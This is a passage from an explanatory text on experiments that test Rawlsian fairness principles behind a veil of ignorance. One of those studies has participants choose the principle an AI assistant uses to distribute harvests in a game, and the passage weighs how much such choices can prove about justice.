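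Participants also had only two options, so someone who wanted the assistant to raise everyone to a decent minimum and then collect as many trees as possible could not choose that, and might have chosen to help the worst-off as the closest alternative. Most of the 81 student groups might have done the same if given only those two options. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing mixed principles for this reason.

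### How much the choices prove

Frohlich and Oppenheimer believe that experiments can help discover what is fair. They argue that philosophers who imagine an impartial choice bring their own experiences and interests to it, whereas a real group has to reach agreement among people whose experiences and interests differ. To check whether the students' backgrounds explained their choices, they compared Polish and North American participants, who differed in their attitudes to risk and minorities and in their economic ambitions. The principles that members preferred before the discussion predicted which one their group chose, but these differences did not.

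Such agreement is evidence about what people from several countries find acceptable, and anyone who tests principles against considered judgments should take it into account. But the participants were all university students, who may share assumptions that other people reject. Scanlon's criticism of Harsanyi also applies, because a student who drew the lowest income had agreed to take that chance, while nobody born into poverty has.

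The experiments also lack the high stakes that Rawls relied on in his argument for maximin, since participants risked no more than a small payment. The results count against a general prediction that people behind a veil will raise the lowest position no matter what others lose, but they don't show what people would choose with their religious freedom at stake. They also cannot show whether people ought to choose that way. Weidinger and colleagues say that their evidence can inform the debate about principles but cannot settle it.

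Some of their evidence bears on Rawls's claim that people should agree only to principles they could honor later. After the game, the researchers gave each participant a new field at random and asked which principle they would choose for another round. In the study of 890 people, some participants who had chosen to help the worst-off would now do better under the other principle. Among them, 66 percent of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30 percent of those who had known their field. Only 29 percent of people who had chosen the largest harvest behind the veil kept their choice when they would do better by switching. This fits Rawls's view that people find it easier to remain committed to helping the worst-off than to maximizing a total. However, the extra round was hypothetical, and the largest harvesting bonus was £1.50, much less than people would give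 up through a lifetime of higher taxes.
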